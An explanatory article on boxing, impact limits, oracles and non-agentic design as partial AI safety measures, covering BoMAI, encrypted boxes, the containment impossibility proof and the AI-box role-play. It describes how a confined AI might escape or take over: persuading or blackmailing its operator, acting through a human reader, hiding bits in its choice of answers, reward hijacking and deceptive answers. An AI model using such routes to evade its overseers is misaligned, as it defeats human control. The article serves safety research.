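# Boxing and non-agentic AI as partial safety measures

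## What counts as a partial safety measure

Boxing and non-agentic design are two families of proposals for making a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe without first making it want the right things. Boxing means running the system on an isolated machine and restricting its inputs and outputs. Non-agentic design means building a system that predicts, explains or computes but pursues no goals of its own. AI may one day reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, and after that superintelligence, which would far exceed any human at nearly all such work. Both families of proposals respond to the fact that nobody yet knows how to give such a system the motives its makers intend. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues already found the general problem considerably harder than expected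 and turned to a narrower design. The question is whether isolating an AI, or building it without goals, helps while that problem remains unsolved.

Boxing and non-agentic AI are partial safety measures in that they lower the chance or size of a disaster without making the AI aligned. This definition relies on a distinction between alignment and safety that Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, drew in a 2022 essay, revised in January 2026. He calls an AGI aligned when its motivations are the ones its designers intended, and safe when its actions cause nothing its designers would consider a catastrophic accident. "Accident" excludes deliberate misuse, so an obedient AGI that someone uses to commit mass murder still counts as safe, much as specialists in nuclear weapons safety do not count an authorised launch as a safety failure.

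An aligned AGI can still be unsafe. Suppose its designers ask it to build a more capable successor with equally good intentions, but it makes a mistake and produces one with the wrong motives, which escapes control and kills everyone. It is also possible to have safety without alignment, if nobody understands an AGI's aims but it runs under constraints so tight that no action available to it could cause a catastrophe.

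Byrnes worries less about the blundering AGI. He expects that if alignment were solved, people could muddle through to safety, because they could ask a system that sincerely wanted to help to point out the flaws in their instructions. He concedes that engineers might learn to align an AGI for technical problems but not for reasoning about human values, where they would most need its help. Partial measures are meant for the case where alignment is unsolved.

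### Limiting what a system can do, or what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two standard terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists boxing as a capability control method, along with several less familiar ones. Stunting limits the system's faculties or its information. Tripwires are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set limit. Incentive methods arrange the system's environment so that cooperating serves its goals, for instance by discounting future rewards so steeply that a long-term plot is not worth the immediate risk of detection.

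The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists Bostrom's four kinds of motivation selection: direct specification (writing down the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system modest aims that limit its activity), indirect normativity (specifying a procedure for finding the right values) and augmentation (starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it smarter).

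Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" (2025), draws a similar distinction between option control and motivation control. He objects that the debate focuses on the extremes. Some writers want an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and others want safeguards that hold however bad the AI's motives are, but most good behaviour in the real world comes from a mix of the two. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and also by teaching children that it is wrong. Few people would deserve trust if their good behaviour depended on only one of these.

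His framework shows how the halves combine. An AI considering whether to "go rogue", meaning to seize power that nobody meant it to have, compares its best rogue option with its best compliant one. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance of success, *W* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, *C* its distaste for what it would have to do along the way, and *N* its satisfaction with complying. As a rough inequality, going rogue is the rational choice when

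*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* > *N*

With the invented values *W* = 100, *F* = −50, *C* = 10, *N* = 20 and *p* = 0.6, the left side is 30 and the AI goes rogue. A somewhat tighter box that lowers *p* to 0.5 reduces the left side to 15, so the same AI with the same motives complies. Raising *C* to 25 instead, through training that instils a stronger aversion to deceit, also lowers the left side to 15. Either measure can therefore change the AI's behaviour even if it is imperfect.

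The arithmetic also shows that small adjustments to the box or the AI's scruples stop mattering when takeover is almost certain to succeed. Much of the classic literature imagines a superintelligence with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a version in which takeover is easy and many paths lead to it. Then *p* approaches 1 and the left side in the example climbs towards 90. The risk of failure no longer deters the AI, and it can choose the path it objects to least. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but far from certain, because other AIs only slightly weaker would already exist and could help guard the new one.

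Byrnes considers four routes to safety without alignment: boxing, data curation, impact limits and non-agentic AI. Byrnes does not claim that this list is complete. Boxing is simply capability control, and the problem is that an AI with no influence on the world is useless.

Data curation corresponds to the informational kind of stunting. The designers keep the AGI from learning that humans exist and are running it on a computer, on the theory that it cannot deceive people it doesn't know about. One version is a "mathematician AGI" that knows mathematics but nothing about the physical world. Another puts the AGI in a virtual world without telling it so. Byrnes doubts that the AGI would remain ignorant, because if it can reflect on its own workings, it could examine how it is put together and guess that somebody built it. He notes that humans often wonder whether they live in a simulation,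 despite having no direct evidence. Bostrom has the same worry about stunting in general, since a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. Byrnes's more important objection is that a mathematician AGI would produce good proofs but would not stop other groups from building AGIs that act in the real world. He still favours testing an AGI in a virtual world before giving it access to the real one.

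Non-agentic AI fits Bostrom's scheme less neatly. A commenter on the reading guide suggested that it might count as capability control, but only relative to the book's unstated assumption that anything smart is an agent.

### Impact limits

People intuitively recognize that some actions, such as stripping the oxygen from the atmosphere, have a larger impact than others, such as making a sandwich. If engineers could hold an AI to low-impact actions, its motives might not matter much. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a well-known test case in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate and do nothing else. The task requires technology far beyond today's, so an AI that could do it would be powerful, and the difficulty is in getting such an AI to do nothing else.

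The usual method subtracts a penalty from the AI's score:

score = reward for the task − λ × impact

Here λ is a number that sets how heavily impact counts, and "impact" measures how far the world departs from some baseline, often the world in which the AI had done nothing. Counting physical changes is a poor measure, because every action disturbs countless particles and most of the disturbances are harmless. The researcher Alex Turner instead proposed attainable utility preservation, which compares how well the AI could pursue each of a wide range of goals unrelated to the task after the action with how well it could have pursued them after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the differences, whether the AI's ability rises or falls. Seizing a power station would make the AI better at almost any goal, so the penalty would be large even if the designers had told the AI nothing about human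 values.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any such measure could succeed. In an online exchange with Turner in 2018, he named three properties that seem impossible to combine: objectivity (the measure does not depend on human values), safety (it rules out every catastrophic plan) and non-trivialness (the AI can still do something useful). It is easy to imagine a measure with any two of them. For example, a penalty that always exceeds the permitted budget is objective and safe, but it prevents the AI from doing anything. Shah also gave a harder example, in which an AI is asked to design a robot that cares for the elderly. A strict measure would forbid the design because the knowledge in it might help somebody build a dangerous AGI. He suspected that a measure loose enough to allow the design would also allow some catastrophic plan.

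Turner replied that this was an argument from failure of imagination. He said that after two months of work by one person, the method had already removed several problems that had looked insoluble, and that the faults of one measure were not enough to support a claim about every possible measure. Shah agreed that he had no proof, but said that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain why the argument does not apply to it.

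Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects at the AI company DeepMind, agreed with Shah in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Her host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of someone who deliberately interferes with the climate so that a hurricane strikes an important city. That surely counts as a side effect, but it is hard to say what distinguishes it from other changes in the weather, except that people care about the city. Krakovna answered that a measure both useful and independent of values is probably impossible. Like Shah's claim, hers is an expert judgement and not a theorem, but it carries some weight because her own field would gain most if he were wrong.

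If one of the three properties has to be given up, objectivity is the obvious choice, since nobody wants an unsafe or useless AI. That leaves something like an AI that respects human norms about which changes are acceptable. Byrnes thinks the only way to achieve this in a brain-like AGI is to make it want to follow the norms. The impact limit would then be a proposal about which motives to instil rather than a substitute for alignment. Bostrom's scheme similarly classes domesticity as a way of shaping an AI's motivation. An engineer could instead put the limit in a separate filter that blocks high-impact actions from outside. Byrnes's reason would not apply to that design, but Shah's would, because the filter would still need information about what people care about.

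### What makes a system an agent

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense and a phone's route planner is not, although both search through possible routes and may use the same map and algorithm. The planner computes the quickest route and displays it, and the computation doesn't depend on whether the driver will follow it. The car turns its wheels because of where it predicts the turn will take it, then observes the result and corrects. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the car looks for another way to the destination.

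Whether a program is an agent depends on how it selects its output, not on how intelligent it is or how it looks. Suppose a company changes a route planner to show whichever route makes drivers most likely to stop at a sponsor's restaurant. The screen looks the same, but the program now chooses what to display for its effect on the person reading it, which makes it a modest kind of agent.

An AI can be an agent and still be far from dangerous. Carlsmith sets out what else it needs before it will seek power in the way that worries people. Its plans must drive its behaviour, whereas a language model might be able to plan while some other process determines what it writes. It must keep to a plan long enough to carry it out, and know enough about the world to recognise that power would help. It must also give at least a little weight to consequences far enough in the future for the power to be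 useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code, for example, may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

A safety measure could target any of these conditions. Carlsmith thinks systems that lack one or more of them could probably do a large amount of useful intellectual work. But he also thinks that existing AI agents meet many of the conditions, and that training a system for a task as innocuous as predicting the next word could unintentionally produce some of them.

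### Two questions to ask of each measure

Whether a measure lowers the risk and whether it could replace solving alignment are questions that need different evidence. Comparing the same AI with and without the safeguard is enough to answer the first, as in the example where a tighter box lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.5. The second needs much stronger evidence, because the safeguard would have to work whatever the AI's goals were, at the level of ability that makes the AI worth building, and in a world where other developers may not use it.

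Some critics of the worry about AI have thought that simple controls would be enough. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, asked why people could not just pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem and said that if an AI makes decisions people regret, they will change its algorithms. Both replies assume that people would notice the trouble in time and that the AI would not try to stop them. Those assumptions are in dispute when the AI is a capable agent with its own motives.

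*Superintelligence 13* gives arguments for and against boxing, stunting and tripwires. These measures seem only to stall a superintelligence, so, like a slowdown in AI research, they would help while people look for something better but become useless once a less careful developer releases an unconstrained rival. But this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might turn out to be nearly as useful as an aligned one if people dealt with it in the right way, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore grant that boxing may add some safety but do not expect it to hold an AGI in the long term.

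Byrnes thinks such measures can help somewhat. He particularly wants secure, convenient sandboxes (software environments that keep a program's actions away from real systems) where an AGI can act erratically while its motives are still forming. But he does not think any of these measures removes the need to solve alignment, because each seems to him either implausible or so restrictive that it amounts to not building AGI.

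## A computer sealed in a room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most complete design for a boxed AGI, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The design seals the AI in a room and is also meant to leave it with no reason to care what happens outside. The AI is "myopic" because it looks no further ahead than the end of the current session.

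BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an agent that picks the actions it expects to bring the most numerical reward. People intend the reward to encourage the agent to do a task, but a well-known danger is that a sufficiently capable agent could get more by seizing control of the source of the reward and neutralising anyone who might take that control back. Cohen and colleagues regard this "reward hijacking" as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. They keep reward as BoMAI's only goal and try to design the system so that power over the world would not bring it any reward.

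### Why the agent should not care about the outside

The computer running BoMAI is in a room with a human operator and one door. BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit, and the door stays locked until the episode ends. If the operator presses the button to leave, every remaining step gets a reward of 0, and the episode ends before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, which locks the door again.

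Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60. BoMAI keeps the reward from those 60 steps and gets none for the other 40. It chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for this episode. Those actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are final. No change in the outside world can therefore increase BoMAI's reward, so it would have no incentive to take over the world even if it knew exactly how.

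In Carlsmith's inequality, an ordinary box lowers *p*, the AI's chance of succeeding if it goes rogue, while this room is meant to lower *W*, the value the AI places on success, to zero. If the other numbers from the earlier example stay the same, the left side is −10 even when success is certain, below the 20 the AI gets from complying. If the design worked, it would deter the AI even when ordinary confinement no longer does.

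The walls are still necessary because if a message could get out during an episode, BoMAI might recruit help in time to change its rewards, and it would again have a reason to seek power. The operator is there to judge work that a program can't score, such as a proposal for a research programme, rather than for safety. Tasks that a program can score don't need an operator in the room.

In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from the results. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen did not let the agent explore by itself. In the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, his forum post about the design, he explained that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that produced a high reward.

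### What the theorems prove

The argument so far describes how the room really works, but BoMAI acts on its own model of the world, which it has to learn and might get wrong. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that an episode's rewards remain stored in the computer's memory after the episode ends. BoMAI might suppose that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits BoMAI's experience exactly as well as the correct one, so more experience of the same kind would not refute it.

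Their solution is to build in a preference for models that use little memory while an episode is running. BoMAI considers an enormous set of possible world-models, each of them a program. Before it sees any evidence, it gives each program a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells that the program may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes a program may use as much memory as it likes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode only has to keep track of the room, and can catch up on everything else afterwards. A model in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world and the outside world then changes the rewards should need more cells. If it needs ten more, then a β of 0.5 makes it 1,024 times less likely at the start, other things being equal, and a β of 0.1 makes it ten billion times less likely.

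Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this agent. In the long run, its expected reward in each episode is at least as high as the mentor would have earned, and its calls on the mentor dwindle towards zero. They call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task that the operator can reward, and they suspect that the agent would in fact far surpass humans. The safety result concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused:

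as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with benign models) → 1

These theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, the set of models has to be so large that BoMAI would need to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their work to minimax, an idealised game-playing method that came long before programs could beat champions.

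The safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one. This assumption is plausible but unproven. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compare successful learning programs on ten simulated control tasks and find that larger tasks tended to need larger neural networks. The widest layer had 8 units for balancing a pendulum and 1,600 for a difficult walking task. An easier walking task of the same nominal size needed only 400, so the measure is rough, and they claim only to have shown that the assumption can be tested. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

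Even if all this holds, the theorem shows only that BoMAI will probably become harmless after some episode, which might be the tenth or the ten-billionth. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be harmless from the start. They argue that the mentor's episodes could quickly teach it that an open door means no more reward, and that it should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans. They call this argument "hand-waving". A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still makes only informal claims about the period before the limit.

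*How BoMAI Might fail*, a forum post, illustrates the gap with a story in which an angel stops BoMAI each time it tries to take over the world after an episode has ended. BoMAI eventually learns that such plans never work, so the angel has to step in only finitely many times, which is all that a guarantee in the limit requires. In reality there is no angel, and the first attempt might succeed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in the discussion of Cohen's post: this kind of safety is easier to get if one implicitly assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. Cohen replied that he had built the proof so that it did not depend on the agent trying dangerous plans and failing. The memory penalty does avoid that dependence, since it counts against a bad model before the agent ever acts on it. This is a reason for optimism about the early episodes, but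 it does not prove that they are safe.

### The walls

An appendix to the paper describes a room that could keep information in. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, then another near-vacuum, then a second concrete box. A Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio waves, encloses all of it. The computer is built into the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass box, and blocking one of them ends the episode and unlocks the doors. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would still be much safer than coal mining, and that a nation or a large company could easily afford the room.

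Most of these precautions restrain the operator, whom BoMAI might have persuaded to help it. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only through vibrations in matter, moving objects, light or gravitational waves. They also assume that a person with only a body and clothes cannot start a nuclear reaction or control any particles from the body that pass through glass. Vibration is the hardest channel to block, because the glass box needs a solid support and the operator could tap on it. The support would therefore dampen vibrations and mask the rest with random noise. This is feasible in principle because a human body can produce only a limited amount of energy during an episode, although Cohen and colleagues leave the engineering unfinished. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a typical person blocks about one every few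 years.

The case for these walls depends on having a complete list of the ways information can travel. An AI much better at physics than any human might find one that isn't listed, and BoMAI would have a motive to use it if it could affect the current episode's reward. Still, the list follows known physics, and the design leaves the AI very little it could use to escape. Byrnes is quite optimistic that people could build a leakproof box if they really tried, and he cites this appendix as a model, though he has doubts about what anyone would do with such a box.

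### What the operator gets

BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a correct answer helps it only as far as the operator can recognise that the answer is correct. Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, imagined asking it whether a set of symptoms called for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would get more reward by saying no, because an operator who hears "yes" will leave for the hospital and the remaining steps will earn nothing. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room.

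He and his colleagues consider deception tolerable here because it would not be catastrophic, so people can keep experimenting until the answers improve. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can take the next proposal into the room and ask BoMAI for the best argument that it will fail. Christiano was less satisfied, arguing that someone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. *How BoMAI Might fail* adds that a harmful idea could leave the room in the operator's head and spread, even if BoMAI had no incentive to spread it. The post does grant that the design provides some safety with slightly superhuman systems and might produce something useful.

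Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than deception. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it maximum reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the damage. They answer that BoMAI can only affect the outside world through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. But an operator who has to do nothing after an episode also gets no use out of that episode.

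### Safe but useless?

Byrnes describes a procedure that he considers perfectly safe. Operators run a superintelligence of unknown motives on a supercomputer inside the Cohen box, at the bottom of the ocean. After a set time, they cut the power, dredge up the box, burn it unopened, and launch the ashes into the sun. Nobody would spend a fortune on this, because they would learn nothing from it. If a person instead reads blueprints the AI produced and follows them, the containment has a large gap, because the AI can affect the outside world through that person.

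Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, who is supposed to bring miraculous new technology into the world on its behalf. She will have to do many things she does not fully understand, so the AI will be able to act through her. They stress that this is true even if the AI cannot manipulate her. Any channel that lets the AI do good also lets it do harm, so opening one to make the AI useful gives up the safety of isolation.

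This argument proves that an AI with no influence on the world is useless and that one with some influence might do some harm, but not that every useful channel is as dangerous as having no box at all. That conclusion also requires the premise that people could not check anything worth asking for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that verifying that a superintelligence's invention does what it is supposed to do, and nothing else, would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick its users. That seems right for a new kind of factory or organism.

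It is wrong for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a boxed AI has to find the two prime factors of an enormous number and list the smaller one first. Anyone can check the result by multiplying, and only one answer is correct, so a filter that discards wrong answers leaves the AI only the choice of whether to answer. If a problem had 1,024 correct solutions, the AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden message of at most 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. Some work falls between such puzzles and the alien machine because people can check it only partly. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose to box an AI that writes code, let out only the code, and have weaker but more trusted AIs search that code for hidden flaws.

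Boxing is therefore a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the range of uses that offer both depends on how well people can check the AI's output. That range probably narrows as the AI gets smarter, and it excludes much of what companies most want from a superintelligence. Byrnes doubts that it includes anything powerful enough to stop another group from releasing a dangerous AGI. That is a separate objection, since a box can be useful without preventing such a release.

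Cohen and colleagues challenge the dilemma differently. The warning that an AI will misuse any open channel assumes that it has something to gain outside the room. BoMAI's answers do reach the world through what the operator remembers, but the design tries to remove the motive for misusing them. If that worked, the main limit on BoMAI's usefulness would be the operator's judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares now consider the debate rather quaint. Developers connect their AIs to the internet because connected AIs make more money, and the limits they place on the code that AIs run fail regularly. Test sandboxes also failed in 2026.

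### A box made of encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted, is another way to build a leakproof box. Suppose the secret key is 7 and a number is encrypted by multiplying it by the key. Then 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Someone without the key can add these to get 56, and the key's owner can divide that by 7 to get 8, the correct sum. This toy scheme is trivial to break and only handles addition. A fully homomorphic scheme is secure and supports any computation, so a computer can run a whole program while no one without the key can tell what the program is doing.

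Applied to an AI, the technique makes everything that leaves the computation look like noise. If the AI could still affect the world in some detectable way, an observer could tell its encrypted run from that of a harmless program, and the encryption would have failed. As long as the encryption is sound and the key is out of reach, the AI's only usable way out is the output its keepers choose to decrypt.

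Christiano has described how to get something useful from such a box. The keepers ask a dangerous AI to write a friendly one, then destroy the dangerous AI and test its work while it is still encrypted. They decrypt only the test result, a single bit that means pass or fail. If the new AI passes, they run it and decrypt only its output. The scheme requires an automatic test for friendliness, which nobody has and which Christiano acknowledged was probably very difficult to devise. The method could work without a friendliness test on problems that already have a reliable automatic test of their own.

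Homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computing power. When IBM announced the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* that it was important to separate the theoretical from the practical. A more recent proposal, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, concludes that every scheme for ordinary computers is either too narrow or needs too much computation. These schemes also depend on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a superintelligence might find one of them easy. The proposal instead uses a scheme that needs no such assumption and slows a program down by at most a factor of three, but runs only on a quantum computer.

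Even perfect encryption has to run on a physical machine. During the Second World War, the American military encrypted messages with a device called the 131-B2, using a method that is provably unbreakable. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that the device gave off radio signals that let him read the original message. The person who proposed the cryptographic box thinks this leak would not affect it, but still gives it only about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence that wanted to get out. They would decrypt nothing, and consider even 256 bits of output, about 32 characters of text, too much. The box would be a safeguard for an AI that somebody was going to run anyway, and would be about as useful as the box on the seabed.

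### Limits that bind a superintelligence too

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build defences on those limits. They reject the idea that a superintelligence could do practically anything, which is a common reason for despair about boxes. They present their view as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that perfect containment is possible.

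Their main illustration has two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan becomes steadily more capable, until it can invent new physics, and the defenders keep adding protection. They take their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Intelligence doesn't help against a one-time pad. If AIvan intercepts three scrambled letters, one possible key turns them into YES and another turns them into NOW, and nothing in the letters favours either key. AIvan has to get the key itself, and each attempt takes time and risks detection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater see making attacks slow and risky as the realistic aim of security. They also point out that persuasion doesn't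 always work, and that requiring several people to act together makes it harder.

Critics reply that even human attackers have already beaten many of these defences. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a secure system and outside networks. They also object that the report relies on repeated security reviews, and there might be no time for these if AI improves quickly. They add that AIvan would have many targets besides one message, and that power stations, water supplies, weapons and self-driving cars would all need protection. They do see one great advantage in defending the targets, which is that it would work against an AI released by anyone, whereas a box protects only against the AI inside it.

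The objection about human attackers is weaker than it looks, because a broken air gap does not show that a one-time pad would break. It does show that attackers bypass the strong part of a defence, and no law of physics guarantees that the rest is strong. The message scenario is also easier than boxing because Alice and Bob need nothing from AIvan and can shut it out completely. The keepers of a boxed AI want its answers, and they cannot use a one-time pad to check whether an answer is safe to use.

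### What computability theory proves

The most sweeping claim against boxes is that containment is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They start from the halting problem in theoretical computer science, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

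The proof then turns a harm detector into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always determine correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever halts, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when *T* halts. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore determine whether *T* halts on *I*. No procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

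This is a valid proof that no perfect and fully general harm detector exists. It has little bearing on a particular box, since a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solvable in each case that matters. For example, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of such problems with "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping, and mention about 40 five-state programs that nobody had been able to settle. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and checked the whole proof by computer. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. A superintelligence would be incomparably harder to analyse, but for reasons other than general undecidability.

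The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which a control strategy must stop the program whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Real safeguards can be more cautious and block some harmless behavior too. A filter that blocks everything is easy to compute and never lets anything harmful through, and one that releases only answers it can verify is nearly as simple. A time limit, which BoMAI's episodes have, also helps. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, but running it for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour. The proof itself assumes that running *T* on a computer sealed off from the world hurts nobody.

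Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, and mention train scheduling as an application. But they think the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want for problems such as epidemics and climate change. They also acknowledge that total isolation would work but would forfeit the benefits. Here they repeat the argument about usefulness, which the mathematics does not strengthen.

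The result does not favour alignment over boxing either. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, shows that every non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes is undecidable, so a perfect general test for good behaviour is as impossible as one for harm. People run billions of programs every day without such a test, and they concede that this has been safe enough in practice. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

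## A question-answering system with a narrow output

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom chose this narrower design in *Thinking inside the box*. Their oracle operates no machinery and can affect the world only by sending text to its questioners, who then decide what to do. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, is a later and more elaborate design of a related kind.

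A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists the dangers. An oracle could persuade its keepers to release it, perhaps by offering them a world without hunger or disease, or by playing on rivalries between them. It could supply brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. The economy could come to depend on it so heavily that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Its owners could use its answers for selfish or destructive ends. The first two dangers arise only if the oracle has goals it shouldn't have, but the other two could arise even with an honest oracle.

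The same paper gives reasons to study oracles anyway. Confinement at least closes the physical routes of escape, which would be numerous for an AI with access to factories. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This advantage only makes the goal simpler to state. Designers would still have to give the AI motives that lead it to answer accurately and not plot against them.

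The paper also suggests testing an oracle by asking it only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random sample of a thousand answers. The keepers should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't tell which answers they will check. If it lied in 1% of its answers, the chance of finding no lie in the sample would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if it lied only once in 10,000 answers, it would pass about 90% of the time, and one lie at the right moment might be enough to do serious harm. The test also excludes the questions that people most want a superintelligence to answer, because they could not check the answers.

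### The reader as a channel

Even if an oracle can't escape its box, it can act through the person who reads its answers, as Yudkowsky and Soares warned about boxes in general. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this person Alice. Suppose she asks for a cure for a disease, and the oracle prints a procedure with 300 steps. She buys the chemicals, follows the steps and gives the product to patients. She understands each step well enough to carry it out, but she can't tell what the product does apart from curing the disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

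This argument is distinct from the claim that a clever AI could talk its way out of a box, though people often confuse the two. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both, but the two problems need different remedies. A stubborn gatekeeper helps against persuasion but not against a flawed procedure. Laboratory tests may find the flaw, but they won't stop the AI from persuading a gatekeeper.

Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* argued that an oracle would be easier to regulate because its output is narrow. It proposed that an AGI should be allowed to do nothing except put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have at least some chance of verifying compliance with such a rule, whereas a rule that an AI agent must have a "low impact" would be blurry and hard to enforce. A commenter objected that the pixels also change what happens in the reader's brain, so the rule is less clear-cut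 than it looks. Byrnes replied that he was assuming an oracle that gave honest and non-manipulative answers, and asking only whether it would be worth having. In 2022 he added a note that the post no longer reflected his thinking. The rule would still help keep an AI away from robots and bank accounts, but an auditor who inspects the screen learns little about what people will do after reading it.

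### Talking its way out

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a role-play for people who said that nothing an AI could type would make them release it. He played the AI, the other person played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He won both. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more games and lost two.

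The rules he wrote after the second game favour the gatekeeper in some ways. The gatekeeper can be illogical, step out of character or refuse to be convinced, as long as the conversation continues. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI player also can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The games therefore test only whether the gatekeeper can be talked into a voluntary release, and they provide no evidence about the route through Alice.

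Nobody has published transcripts of Yudkowsky's games. Under his rules, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. He reasoned that people who read a winning argument would say it would not have worked on them, even though a different argument might have. The rule also prevents outsiders from checking what happened. Even the stakes are unclear. In a footnote to the book's supplement, Yudkowsky recalls a game in which the gatekeeper put up $20 against his $0 and paid after losing, which does not match the terms of either of the first two games. He has called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

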